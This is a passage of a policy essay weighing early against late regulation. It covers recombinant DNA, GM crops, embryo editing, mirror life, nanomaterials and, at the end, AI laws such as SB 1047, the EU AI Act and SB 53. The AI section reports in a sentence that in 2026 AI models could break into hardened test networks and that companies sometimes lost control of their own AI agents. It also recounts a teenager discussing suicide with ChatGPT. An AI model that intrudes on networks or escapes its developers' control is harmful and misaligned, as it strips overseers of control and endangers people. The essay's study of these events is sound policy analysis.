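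Supporters of early regulation like this case because scientists stopped before anyone had fallen ill. Sceptics like it because the people who understood the work wrote the rules, and the government enforced them by threatening to withhold grants instead of creating a new agency. The Foresight Institute later drew on this experience when it drafted guidelines for molecular nanotechnology.

The rules were easy to change partly because they weren't a statute. The director of NIH could revise them after consulting an advisory committee, and researchers kept asking for revisions. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate recombinant DNA, and Congress considered several other bills, but none passed. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, removing them would have required another act of Congress.

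The timing also helped. Genentech was founded only two months before the guidelines came out, so there was no established industry defending its products. This is the early window for compromise that Mandel describes.

Nobody has traced an outbreak to these experiments. The 1976 precautions might have prevented one, but researchers have since done enormous numbers of similar experiments under much lighter rules, again without an outbreak, so most of the early precautions were probably unnecessary. The case is good evidence that an early rule can do little harm if the people in charge are able and willing to loosen it. It is much weaker evidence that such rules can contain a real danger, because most of these experiments don't seem to have posed one. The rules also couldn't bind a government that meant harm. A Soviet delegation joined the consensus at Asilomar while the Soviet Union was secretly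 expanding its biological weapons programme.

### Crops in the United States and Europe

In 1986 the White House decided that existing laws and agencies could handle genetically modified products. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a crop might become a plant pest, the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate crops that make their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food. The European Community, which became the EU, passed a dedicated law in 1990 and replaced it in 2001. Every genetically modified crop there needs authorisation, and national governments vote on each application after scientists have assessed the risk.

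The American system led to far more planting of modified crops than the European one. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes and tracks biotech crops, counted 71.5 million hectares of them in the United States in 2019. Spain and Portugal, the only EU countries growing any, together had about 112,000 hectares. American regulators have cleared more than 100 modified crop varieties for planting, while EU farmers can grow only one, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. The EU has authorised dozens of others for import as food or animal feed.

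Official approval times are a misleading measure of this difference. The agricultural economists Smart, Blum and Wesseler found that approval took an average of 1,763 days in the EU between 1996 and 2015 and 2,467 days in the United States between 1998 and 2015, but the American figure starts with field trials and the European one starts with the application. The averages also leave out applications that never succeed. For example, a company applied in 2001 to grow a maize called 1507 in the EU. Europe's food safety scientists supported it, and in 2013 a court found that the European Commission had wrongly failed to act. In 2014, 19 of 28 governments opposed the maize, which was not enough to reject it under the voting rules, and the governments were still deadlocked in 2017.

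Costs are harder to compare because companies usually seek approval in several countries at once. An industry-commissioned 2022 survey by the consultancy AgbioInvestor put the average cost of bringing a new modified trait to market at $115 million, including about $43 million for regulation, and the average time at 16.5 years. A large seed company can afford the regulatory costs for a maize it will sell worldwide, but a university with a disease-resistant cassava usually can't. These costs therefore probably helped large companies, which many opponents of these crops dislike.

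Europe's caution about genetically modified crops apparently did not make Europeans healthier. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. They also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where people mostly hadn't, and found no pattern suggesting that the crops caused disease. They found no conclusive proof that the crops had directly caused environmental damage either, but they described weeds that had evolved resistance to the weedkiller sprayed on modified crops as a major problem for farmers. That problem came from how farmers used the crops, and the American system did little to prevent it.

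The worst known American lapse involved StarLink, a maize approved only for animal feed because it might cause allergies in people. It turned up in taco shells in 2000, and companies recalled hundreds of products. The Centers for Disease Control tested people who thought they had reacted to it and found no sign of an allergy to the StarLink protein. The rule relied on keeping two kinds of maize apart, and it failed, though luckily the harm to health was slight or nil.

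In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott call the European approach to genetically modified crops discriminatory. Breeders can make a crop resist weedkiller by inserting a gene, or by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. The second method is less precise and causes many unknown mutations, but only the first triggers the full European regulatory procedure. A regulator concerned only with risk would assess the finished plant, regardless of how it was made.

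One reply is that stricter early rules might have saved the technology. Marchant and colleagues quote a version of this argument from an Intel executive, who told Congress that companies had deployed modified crops before paying enough attention to safety and had lost the public's trust. But Europeans had a dedicated law from 1990 and still lost trust, partly because British officials had wrongly assured people that mad cow disease couldn't infect them.

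The comparison supports the sceptics on ordinary crops. Europe's early special regime cost a great deal and has had no measured health benefit. But Europe's caution looks needless partly because Americans grew and ate the crops without waiting. If every country had waited, the evidence that the food was safe would have arrived much later, as Gans's model of learning by use predicts. If one of the crops had been harmful, Europeans would have been glad of the delay. We can also learn little from this record about organisms designed to spread, since maize survives poorly without a farmer.

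### Loosening the European law

The EU has moved to relax its rules. Tools such as CRISPR, which biologists developed from 2012, can make small genetic changes that might also arise through ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants changed this way still fell under the 2001 law. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and national governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, they entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028.

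The regulation divides edited plants into two categories, as the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once a developer proves that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from most of the law on genetically modified organisms, but its seed bags need a label and organic farmers can't use it. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states may ban their cultivation.

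A plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes a known insecticide can't enter category 1, even if conventional breeding could have produced the same change. This exclusion steers companies towards traits that legislators prefer. It may be sensible, given that weeds can become resistant to weedkiller, but it isn't based on how risky the editing is.

The reform leaves plants with genes from unrelated species under the old regime. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no separate pathway for edited farm animals or microorganisms. The Commission also has to write further rules for verifying category 1 plants before the system can work.

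Slovakia and a group led by a German organic breeding association have challenged the regulation in the EU's courts, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (2026) by GMWatch, which campaigns against these crops. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, cited health worries and called the law a matter of business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). A lawsuit doesn't normally suspend an EU law, but a company deciding whether to invest in a new wheat has to allow for the chance that the judges will annul the law.

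So the early regime can be loosened, though slowly and only in part. Ten years will have passed between the court's ruling and the first plants under the new rules. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, a steady benefit that starts ten years late is worth about a third less. That loss is substantial, but much smaller than the loss from the permanent restriction that some sceptics predict.

Rules can also be hard to revise under a light regime. The US Department of Agriculture exempted many gene-edited plants in 2020, but a federal judge in California struck down the rule in December 2024, and the department had to return to its older one. Opponents can sue under either system, so the European delay can't all be blamed on having a dedicated law.

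### Edited embryos

Editing an embryo changes nearly every cell of the future person, including the eggs or sperm, so descendants can inherit the change. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. There was little medical reason to do it, because doctors already had safer ways to stop an infected father from passing on the virus.

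Chinese ministries already had rules that He Jiankui's work violated, and scientists had called for a moratorium in 2015. Vermeer notes that some researchers abroad knew about the work and didn't stop it. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. The early rules failed because nobody with the power to enforce them found out in time. Such work is hard to detect because CRISPR is cheap and a clinic is much easier to hide than a nuclear reactor.

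The births also split scientists over what to do next. In 2019 a prominent group called for countries to adopt a voluntary moratorium on all such pregnancies, while other leading researchers thought another moratorium would be unhelpful. The US National Academies and the World Health Organization then published reports that recommended ways to govern the work but did not strictly recommend a moratorium. In May 2025 three organisations from the gene therapy field called for a ten-year international moratorium. These organisations want to protect treatments that edit a patient's cells without affecting descendants, so they have commercial as well as scientific reasons to distance themselves from edited babies.

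No treaty has made their call binding, so regulation is mostly national. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in budget laws to stop the FDA from considering applications to do so. Some investors are betting that these restrictions will change. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million for research on embryo editing and said it would first try to establish whether the procedure could be safe.

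Ten years is an arbitrary length for a moratorium, because nobody knows how long the safety research will take. The National Academies instead proposed stating what researchers must prove before a first trial, which ties the decision to evidence. A moratorium can give researchers time to reduce the known errors of editing, and most families lose little in the meantime, since couples can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by screening embryos. But laboratory work can't show how an edit affects a person at 60, or that person's children. However long a moratorium lasts, researchers can learn this only by following edited people after they are born.

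### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use left-handed DNA and right-handed proteins. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium.

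They fear that a mirror bacterium could evade the body's defences, which recognise molecules partly by shape. According to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, antibodies and many antibiotics might not work against it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild animals. One objection is that such a bacterium would starve because it couldn't digest most natural food. The 38 scientists replied that it could live on some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol.

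Nobody can make a mirror cell yet. Laboratories have built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but not the much larger structures a cell needs, and biologists haven't built even an ordinary cell from scratch. Experts estimate a mirror cell would take another 10 to 30 years. Ireland found no group known to be working on a mirror organism in July 2026, although the EU, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

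Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that starting with light rules and tightening them later would provide little protection against mirror life, because there are few reliable warning signs to trigger stricter rules and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and to begin by working openly with China. They think secrecy would make each country suspect the other of building a weapon.

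A ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice unusually few benefits. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because they last longer in the body, but chemists can make them without a living cell. A mirror bacterium might make them more cheaply, which was one reason people wanted to create one. It is harder to decide which steps leading to a mirror organism to ban. Banning only the last step might leave a bioterrorist with most of the parts, but banning the parts would stop useful drug research.

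The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that more people might become able to attempt it. But *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, from the American research institute RAND, notes that governments have not yet set out policy responses. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* has brought together experts from several countries, including China and the United States, to write recommendations. In November 2026 RAND was still publishing an introduction to the subject for policymakers, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* by Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues.

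Mirror life makes a stronger case for acting before the evidence is complete than recombinant DNA did. In the 1970s scientists could test the suspect bacteria on mice in a sealed laboratory. Scientists today can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but testing a whole mirror bacterium would mean creating the organism they want to prevent. Waiting for proof would therefore be reckless if the warning is even plausibly right, particularly when so little is lost by not creating mirror life.

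It will be hard to tell whether restraint is working, because technical obstacles alone would probably keep anyone from creating mirror life in the next ten years.

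## Nanotechnology: proposed bans, voluntary schemes and existing law

Campaigners asked governments to halt parts of nanotechnology in 2002 and 2003, and governments mostly declined. The self-replicating machines that people feared have not appeared. Ordinary nanomaterials reached the market, and the United States took until 2017 to require companies to report what they knew about the nanoscale forms of existing chemicals.

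### Grey goo and the call for a moratorium

The worst fear was that one of Drexler's assemblers might escape and keep copying itself until it had consumed the living world, an outcome known as "grey goo". Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, examined the idea in 2000. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, concluded from his work that grey goo was virtually impossible by accident and quite difficult to cause on purpose. Nobody could test that conclusion, because no such assembler existed.

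In 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, held a workshop modelled on Asilomar to draft voluntary guidelines. Under the guidelines, designers would make sure no replicator could copy itself in the wild, for example by making it depend on a material that doesn't occur in nature. They would also make replicators traceable and avoid designs that could evolve. Insurers might offer discounts to organisations that complied. Developers would share the means of molecular manufacturing only with people who had accepted the guidelines, but nobody had the power to stop them from sharing it more widely.

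In July 2002 the ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its evidence, recorded in the Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002), included a claim made at a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) meeting that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of research animals. In *The Big Down* (2003), which announced an 80-page report, the group complained of "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), it now also wanted to shut down all research on molecular manufacturing and have the United Nations lead an effort to monitor companies.

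The case for halting product sales was much stronger than the case for halting research. Nanomaterials already existed, there was some evidence of harm from animal studies, and laboratories could keep testing them while sales stopped. A ban on molecular manufacturing "even in the laboratory" (the group's phrase, quoted in Reason's *The Smaller the Better*) would have stopped the work that might show whether assemblers were possible.

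The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) opposed halting all nanotechnology research, a broader halt than the ETC Group had asked for. A study that Greenpeace commissioned from Imperial College London was more awkward for the campaigners because it called a moratorium "unpractical and probably damaging", though it warned that governments might impose one anyway if the industry didn't regulate itself.

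Activists repeated the demand in 2006, after dozens of Germans complained of breathing problems from a new bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano and several went to hospital. Interest faded when the German government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology. Marchant and colleagues see a double standard, since the injuries were the same whatever had caused them. The episode also shows how little anyone outside the company knew about the product's contents, which is an argument for requiring companies to disclose them.

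### Reynolds's three futures

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared prohibition, military control, and modest regulation with open civilian research.

He thought prohibition would fail because nobody could define what to ban. A ban on building assemblers would leave nearly all the preparatory research legal and lead people to take the last step in secret, while a wider ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would also struggle to find offenders, because the main tools were computers and scanning microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Officials would have to approve any research near the line, which would slow honest scientists without stopping secret ones. Worst of all, the ban would have to be perfect, because if it stopped 99.999 percent of research but missed a few projects run by rogue states, those states would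 have a monopoly and everyone else would have no defence.

Military control would avoid some of this, but Reynolds expected secrecy to make the technology less reliable, because fewer people would look for faults. Military control might also leave Pentagon officials in charge of cures for cancer or old age. He illustrated the absurdities of secrecy with American nuclear law, which treats some information as "born classified". In 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic programme asked the government for a safe to hold weapons calculations he had done on his own. He had no security clearance, so creating them had been illegal.

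That left modest regulation, which Reynolds modelled on the early rules for recombinant DNA. Governments would require laboratories to contain replicators, while professional ethics and built-in safeguards would provide much of the remaining protection. He wanted regulators to move in small steps because strict rules can defeat their own purpose. American law on workplace toxins, for example, was so demanding that by 1990 the agency in charge had regulated only ten substances.

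Reynolds makes a strong case against a worldwide ban, but his objection about rogue states also applies to his own plan. A government that would evade a ban would also ignore a code of ethics. He answers that open research would give everyone else the means to respond. This works only if defences keep up with weapons, and he offers little evidence that they would. The DNA precedent doesn't help his case much, because the bacteria turned out to be fairly harmless, and Reynolds himself thought deliberate abuse of nanotechnology was a bigger danger than accidents.

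He was also thinking mainly of replicators and weapons. The more immediate question was whether it was harmful to breathe in the particles that factories were already making.

### What companies volunteered

The EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary scheme in June 2005 and launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Companies in the basic part would send in what they already knew about their materials, while those in the in-depth part would help produce new safety data. Officials approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

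By the six-month deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). By December 2008 the total had risen to 29 participants and 123 materials. The participants included large chemical companies such as BASF, Dow and DuPont. Only four companies had joined the in-depth part of the program. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions since September 2006, two of them from universities.

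The agency compared the submissions it received with two public lists of nanomaterials and products, and estimated that companies had failed to report about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. This estimate is rough, because one list didn't separate commercial materials from research samples and the other relied on manufacturers' advertising. A more serious problem was that very few of the submissions included a study of whether the material was toxic or what became of it in the environment.

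EPA still called the programme successful. It had learned a good deal about how companies used and handled nanomaterials, and had found several companies that should already have notified it under existing law. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) took the same figures as proof of failure, as did Shudtz (2009), in *Out of Hibernation*. The programme worked fairly well as a survey of the industry, but it was meant to give regulators a firmer scientific basis for decisions, and hardly any companies sent the safety data this required.

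The agency concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". As with safer boilers, a company that pays for a toxicity test bears the whole cost, and a bad result gives its customers a reason to buy from a competitor that hasn't tested its own materials.

### Codes of conduct and measurement standards

Some companies did more than the government asked. In 2007 DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense, now the Environmental Defense Fund, published the Nano Risk Framework, a procedure for assessing and managing a nanomaterial's risks from manufacture to disposal. The group was therefore open to voluntary measures, though it became one of the sharpest critics of the EPA's scheme.

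Issues in Science and Technology's *Coordinating Technology Governance* counts the DuPont framework among more than a dozen uncoordinated codes and voluntary schemes for nanotechnology. The International Council on Nanotechnology came closest to coordinating them. It collected safety studies and advice on handling nanomaterials, but its funding came mainly from companies that paid $50,000 a year for membership, and some campaign groups were reluctant to join. The article proposes that each new technology have a committee to bring interested parties together and point out gaps, without taking over regulators' powers.

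Competition did little to reduce the number of schemes because two chemical companies, unlike makers of incompatible video recorders, can follow different codes of conduct for years without losing anything.

Measurement standards did better. ISO, the international standards organisation, set up a committee to agree on terms and test methods. In 2006 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, created a working party that divided the safety testing of 14 representative nanomaterials among its members and others. The United States sponsored tests on silver, cerium oxide, fullerenes and two kinds of carbon nanotube. Scientists had good reason to cooperate, much as makers of compatible products do, because they can't compare results unless they measure the same things in the same way. When the EPA finally wrote a binding rule, it cited ISO documents as examples of how to measure a particle's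 electrical charge and the stability of a mixture, but those documents don't set a safe limit for the dust that factory workers breathe.

### Existing chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA stronger powers over some nanomaterials before there were rules specific to them. Anyone who wants to make a new chemical must first notify the agency, which can limit the chemical's uses and releases, require employers to provide respirators, or order tests. Companies notified the agency of more than 275 nanomaterials between 2005 and its 2024 review, *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*.

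But the law identifies a chemical by its molecules, not by the size of its particles. The agency treats carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, but it treats very fine titanium dioxide as the same substance as the ordinary powder, even if it behaves differently in the lungs. The voluntary scheme was partly meant to fill this gap. When it didn't, the agency used its power to demand information.

The EPA proposed a rule in April 2015 and published the final version in January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) describes it as the first federal environmental regulation to require reporting specifically for nanoscale materials. The rule took effect in August 2017, twelve years after the first public meeting. Environmental Defense Fund (2017) blames the slow progress on opposition from industry and other parts of the government "at every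 step".

EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires a company to report only once on each form of a material, giving its identity, volume, uses, likely exposure and any health data the company already has or can reasonably find. It doesn't require new tests, and the agency stressed that it was not presuming nanomaterials to be harmful. Companies with sales below $11 million a year are exempt, as are small quantities for research. Food, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides come under other laws.

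Even this mild rule raised the problem of definition that Reynolds had predicted for a ban. The agency had to limit it to materials in which particles between 1 and 100 nanometres make up at least 1 percent of the weight, and which are made that way at least partly for a property that depends on size. It also had to decide when a changed material counts as a new form. One test is whether a deliberate change in the process shifts both the average particle size and one of four other properties by more than seven standard deviations. For example, if a powder has a surface area of 50 square metres per gram with a standard deviation of 5, the surface area has to change by more than 35. Without a margin like this, ordinary variation between batches could force a company to file repeatedly.

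The table sets the American schemes side by side.

| Scheme | Period | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, existing information | January to December 2008 | 29 companies and associations, 123 materials |
| Voluntary, new safety data | January to December 2008 | 4 companies |
| Compulsory notice of new chemicals | 2005 to the 2024 review | More than 275 nanomaterials |
| Compulsory reports on nanoscale forms | 2017 to the 2024 review | 37 companies |

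The compulsory reporting rule has produced surprisingly few reports. In the three years to August 2023 the agency received 27. It had expected the rule to require about 360,000 hours of work from industry in the first year and 40,100 in each later year, but its 2024 estimate was 959 hours a year, about 2 percent of the forecast for later years. The rule has been far less of a burden than predicted, but it has also produced far less information. The exemptions may explain much of this, especially the one for information companies had already given the agency. The original forecast may also have been too high, or some companies may be ignoring the rule, but these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

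The European Union also built on a general law, its main chemicals regulation, REACH, which requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year and to supply safety data on them. By 2009 the European Commission had decided that REACH covered nanomaterials, but it did not amend the technical annexes until 2018. Since January 2020 companies have had to identify the nanoscale forms of a substance they register and provide safety information on them. This goes further than the American rule, which requires companies to report only what they already know.

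### How each side reads the record

Sceptics of early regulation can point out that a treaty against self-replicating machines would still have nothing to govern in December 2026. Marchant and Sylvester, in *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology*, expected some kind of international rules eventually, but in 2006 they found it hard to imagine governments negotiating a treaty over hypothetical risks. The environmental treaties that states had agreed on banned only a few chemicals that had clearly done harm, such as the dozen in the Stockholm Convention of 2001. Berube (2012), in *Decision Ethics and Emergent Technologies*, found that nanoscience had been "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He also distrusted arguments from irreversible harm, because people who make them claim to know how a technology will turn out while also claiming to be ignorant about it.

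Advocates of precaution could reply that insurance is sensible even if there is never a fire. That is fair if the precaution imposes little burden. The Foresight guidelines governed nothing either, but they imposed almost no burden, whereas a ban on molecular manufacturing research might have stopped useful chemistry, depending on how broadly governments defined that research. Because no molecular manufacturing machine exists, monitoring the field was enough.

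The advocates of early rules have the stronger argument on nanomaterials. Fifteen years passed between the ETC Group's first call for action and a rule that only calls on American companies to report what they know. No disaster followed, and Berube notes that toxicologists scorned a study linking nanoparticles to deaths at a Chinese factory. But if few companies test their products, a lack of proven harm is only weak evidence that the products are safe.

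People who favour starting with light regulation can claim that the sequence worked, since the voluntary scheme revealed its gaps and the agency then imposed mandatory requirements. But the agency took eight years to do so, and the treaty that Abbott and colleagues hoped soft law would lead to never came about.

The ETC Group's proposed moratorium on products would probably have produced more safety data than the voluntary scheme, because companies would have had to satisfy someone before selling anything. It would also have held back harmless materials. The review of new chemicals was closer to a sensible compromise, because it let the agency demand tests or protective equipment for a particular nanotube while allowing others to go ahead, and it needed no new regulator. Its main fault was a 1976 definition that left out new forms of existing substances.

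## Artificial intelligence: laws, standards and events, 2024 to 2026

Legislators who tried to regulate AI early had the same trouble with definitions as the officials who regulated nanomaterials, and AI changed much faster. The first detailed laws were poorly targeted, much as the sceptics had predicted. But in 2026, AI models became able within months to break into hardened test networks, and companies sometimes failed to control their own AI agents. These developments were closer to what advocates of early rules had feared.

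### SB 1047 and its two numbers

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he said (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have needed a way to turn off models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Many opponents mocked the shutdown requirement as science fiction, though Dean Ball told 80,000 Hours that it had never bothered him much.

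In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed state division for frontier models after hearing from the industry, according to a summary by Bustamante for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Both houses then passed the bill, 48 to 16 and 30 to 9.

The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) and also cost more than $100 million. The second condition was meant to spare small companies, but it made the law depend on the price of computing. A typical AI chip of 2024 could do roughly 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so a model at the threshold needed about 69 million chip-hours:

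10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million

If a chip rented for $2.50 an hour, that training run would cost about $174 million. At $1.25 an hour, it would cost $87 million, and the law wouldn't apply to an identical model. At 25 cents, a developer could use more than five times the compute threshold and still be exempt. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold.

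Developers also found ways to get more ability from less training. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A month later it used V3 to build a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. That model would have met neither condition in SB 1047. Leicht thinks that if the bill had passed, it would have been hard to classify the most advanced models under it within a year.

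Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected to its strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model. Both objections, that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much, follow from judging a model by its size.

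Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

The sceptics were right about SB 1047's threshold, which would have become outdated before the end of the law's first full year. Their case against the rest of the bill is weaker, because audits and incident reports don't depend on finding a perfect threshold. The bill would have required outside audits from January 2026, and the first American state law to require them won't do so until 2028. Ball pointed out in September 2025 that there had been no catastrophe the bill would have prevented, but a single year without a rare event is little evidence of whether the precautions were worth having.

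### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union finished its AI Act in 2024, after more than three years of work. The drafters added the section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and it doesn't fully fit the older rules for systems with a set purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the definition of a "serious incident" covers only AI systems, although the rules for models rely on it too.

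The Act's strictest duties for systems concern "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and school admissions. Companies must manage the risks, keep records, allow human oversight and make their systems suitably accurate. The Act leaves details such as how accurate a system must be to technical standards, and regulators presume that a company complies if it follows an official standard.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing those standards. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but without the standards companies didn't know how to show that they had complied, so the EU postponed the duties.

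| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A year before the first deadline, Ball said that Europe had written 110 pages telling companies to do a good job with AI, and that when companies asked what a good job was, officials asked them what they thought. He expected this to go on for another five years. The delay is good evidence for his view that legislators shouldn't write duties before engineers know how to measure compliance. But it isn't evidence that the harms were imaginary or impossible to foresee, since employers discriminated against job applicants long before they used hiring software.

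Ball gives a better example of an unforeseen harm. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, found that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length. Ball said that neither the AI Act, SB 1047 nor his own AI Action Plan for the White House had mentioned children's safety. He told Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that the AI Act leaves out much of what American voters now worry about.

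He overstates this a little. The Act bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age and causes significant harm, and that ban has applied since February 2025. But its drafters weren't thinking of a general chatbot that becomes a lonely teenager's confidant, and it is far from clear that the ban would cover one. In the United States, lawsuits came before legislation, and OpenAI announced parental controls without a new law. That supports the sceptics' preference for existing liability law, though a court can't act until someone has been hurt.

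China's first rules on AI-generated content became outdated even faster. Regulators issued rules for "deep synthesis" services on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by August 2023 they had a second set in force for "generative AI" (Neuillé, 2025, *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*). Neuillé treats the first set as obsolete. Its vocabulary was obsolete, but its main requirement, that companies label synthetic content, made as much sense after ChatGPT as before, and the second set refers back to it. The Chinese case therefore supports the sceptics' doubts about early definitions more than their doubts about early duties.

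The AI Act's section on general-purpose models has done better than its high-risk rules. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The 10²⁵ figure is another compute threshold, but the European Commission can change it without a new law, and can also designate a model below it that it considers just as capable.

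Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for AI models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). No American regulator has comparable powers under the state laws that followed SB 1047.

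### Later and lighter state laws

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after his veto. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; don't punish whistleblowers |
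| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds any. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

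The legislators also changed how they choose whom to regulate. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York law uses the same revenue figure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating large developers instead of particular models, and the revenue thresholds are a step towards that.

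Their argument is partly practical. A company's methods may change every few months, but the company is easy to find. Ball prefers a threshold based on research and development spending, perhaps $1 billion over a year or two. Companies already track this spending because it is tax-deductible, so if anything they overstate it. A spending threshold would also cover a rich start-up that is building a powerful model but has nothing to sell yet, which a revenue threshold would miss.

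A mistake in the remaining threshold would matter less than it would have under SB 1047, because the duties are lighter. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. This is roughly what people who favor starting with light rules and tightening them later want. Their approach has already had some success, since Illinois tightened the common model by adding audits before its own law took effect.

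But these laws have a large gap. SB 53 allows penalties against a company that breaks its own safety framework, but the company writes that framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Leicht supports such laws because they work regardless of the methods developers use, but he thinks much more than transparency is at stake.

### Standards that companies made themselves

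AI companies have quickly agreed on compatibility standards. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect AI models to outside tools such as calendars and databases. OpenAI and Google, two of its main rivals, adopted it within about six months. Google published a second protocol in April 2025 to let agents from different makers work together. Both protocols now belong to bodies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after shared software.

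No government had to order any of this. The sceptics would predict that, and so would anyone reasoning from the coordination game between North and South, since an agent that can't connect to its customers' software is hard to sell. But the first version of Anthropic's protocol let agents connect to tools without a standard way to check whether they were authorised to use them. The developers added one four months later.

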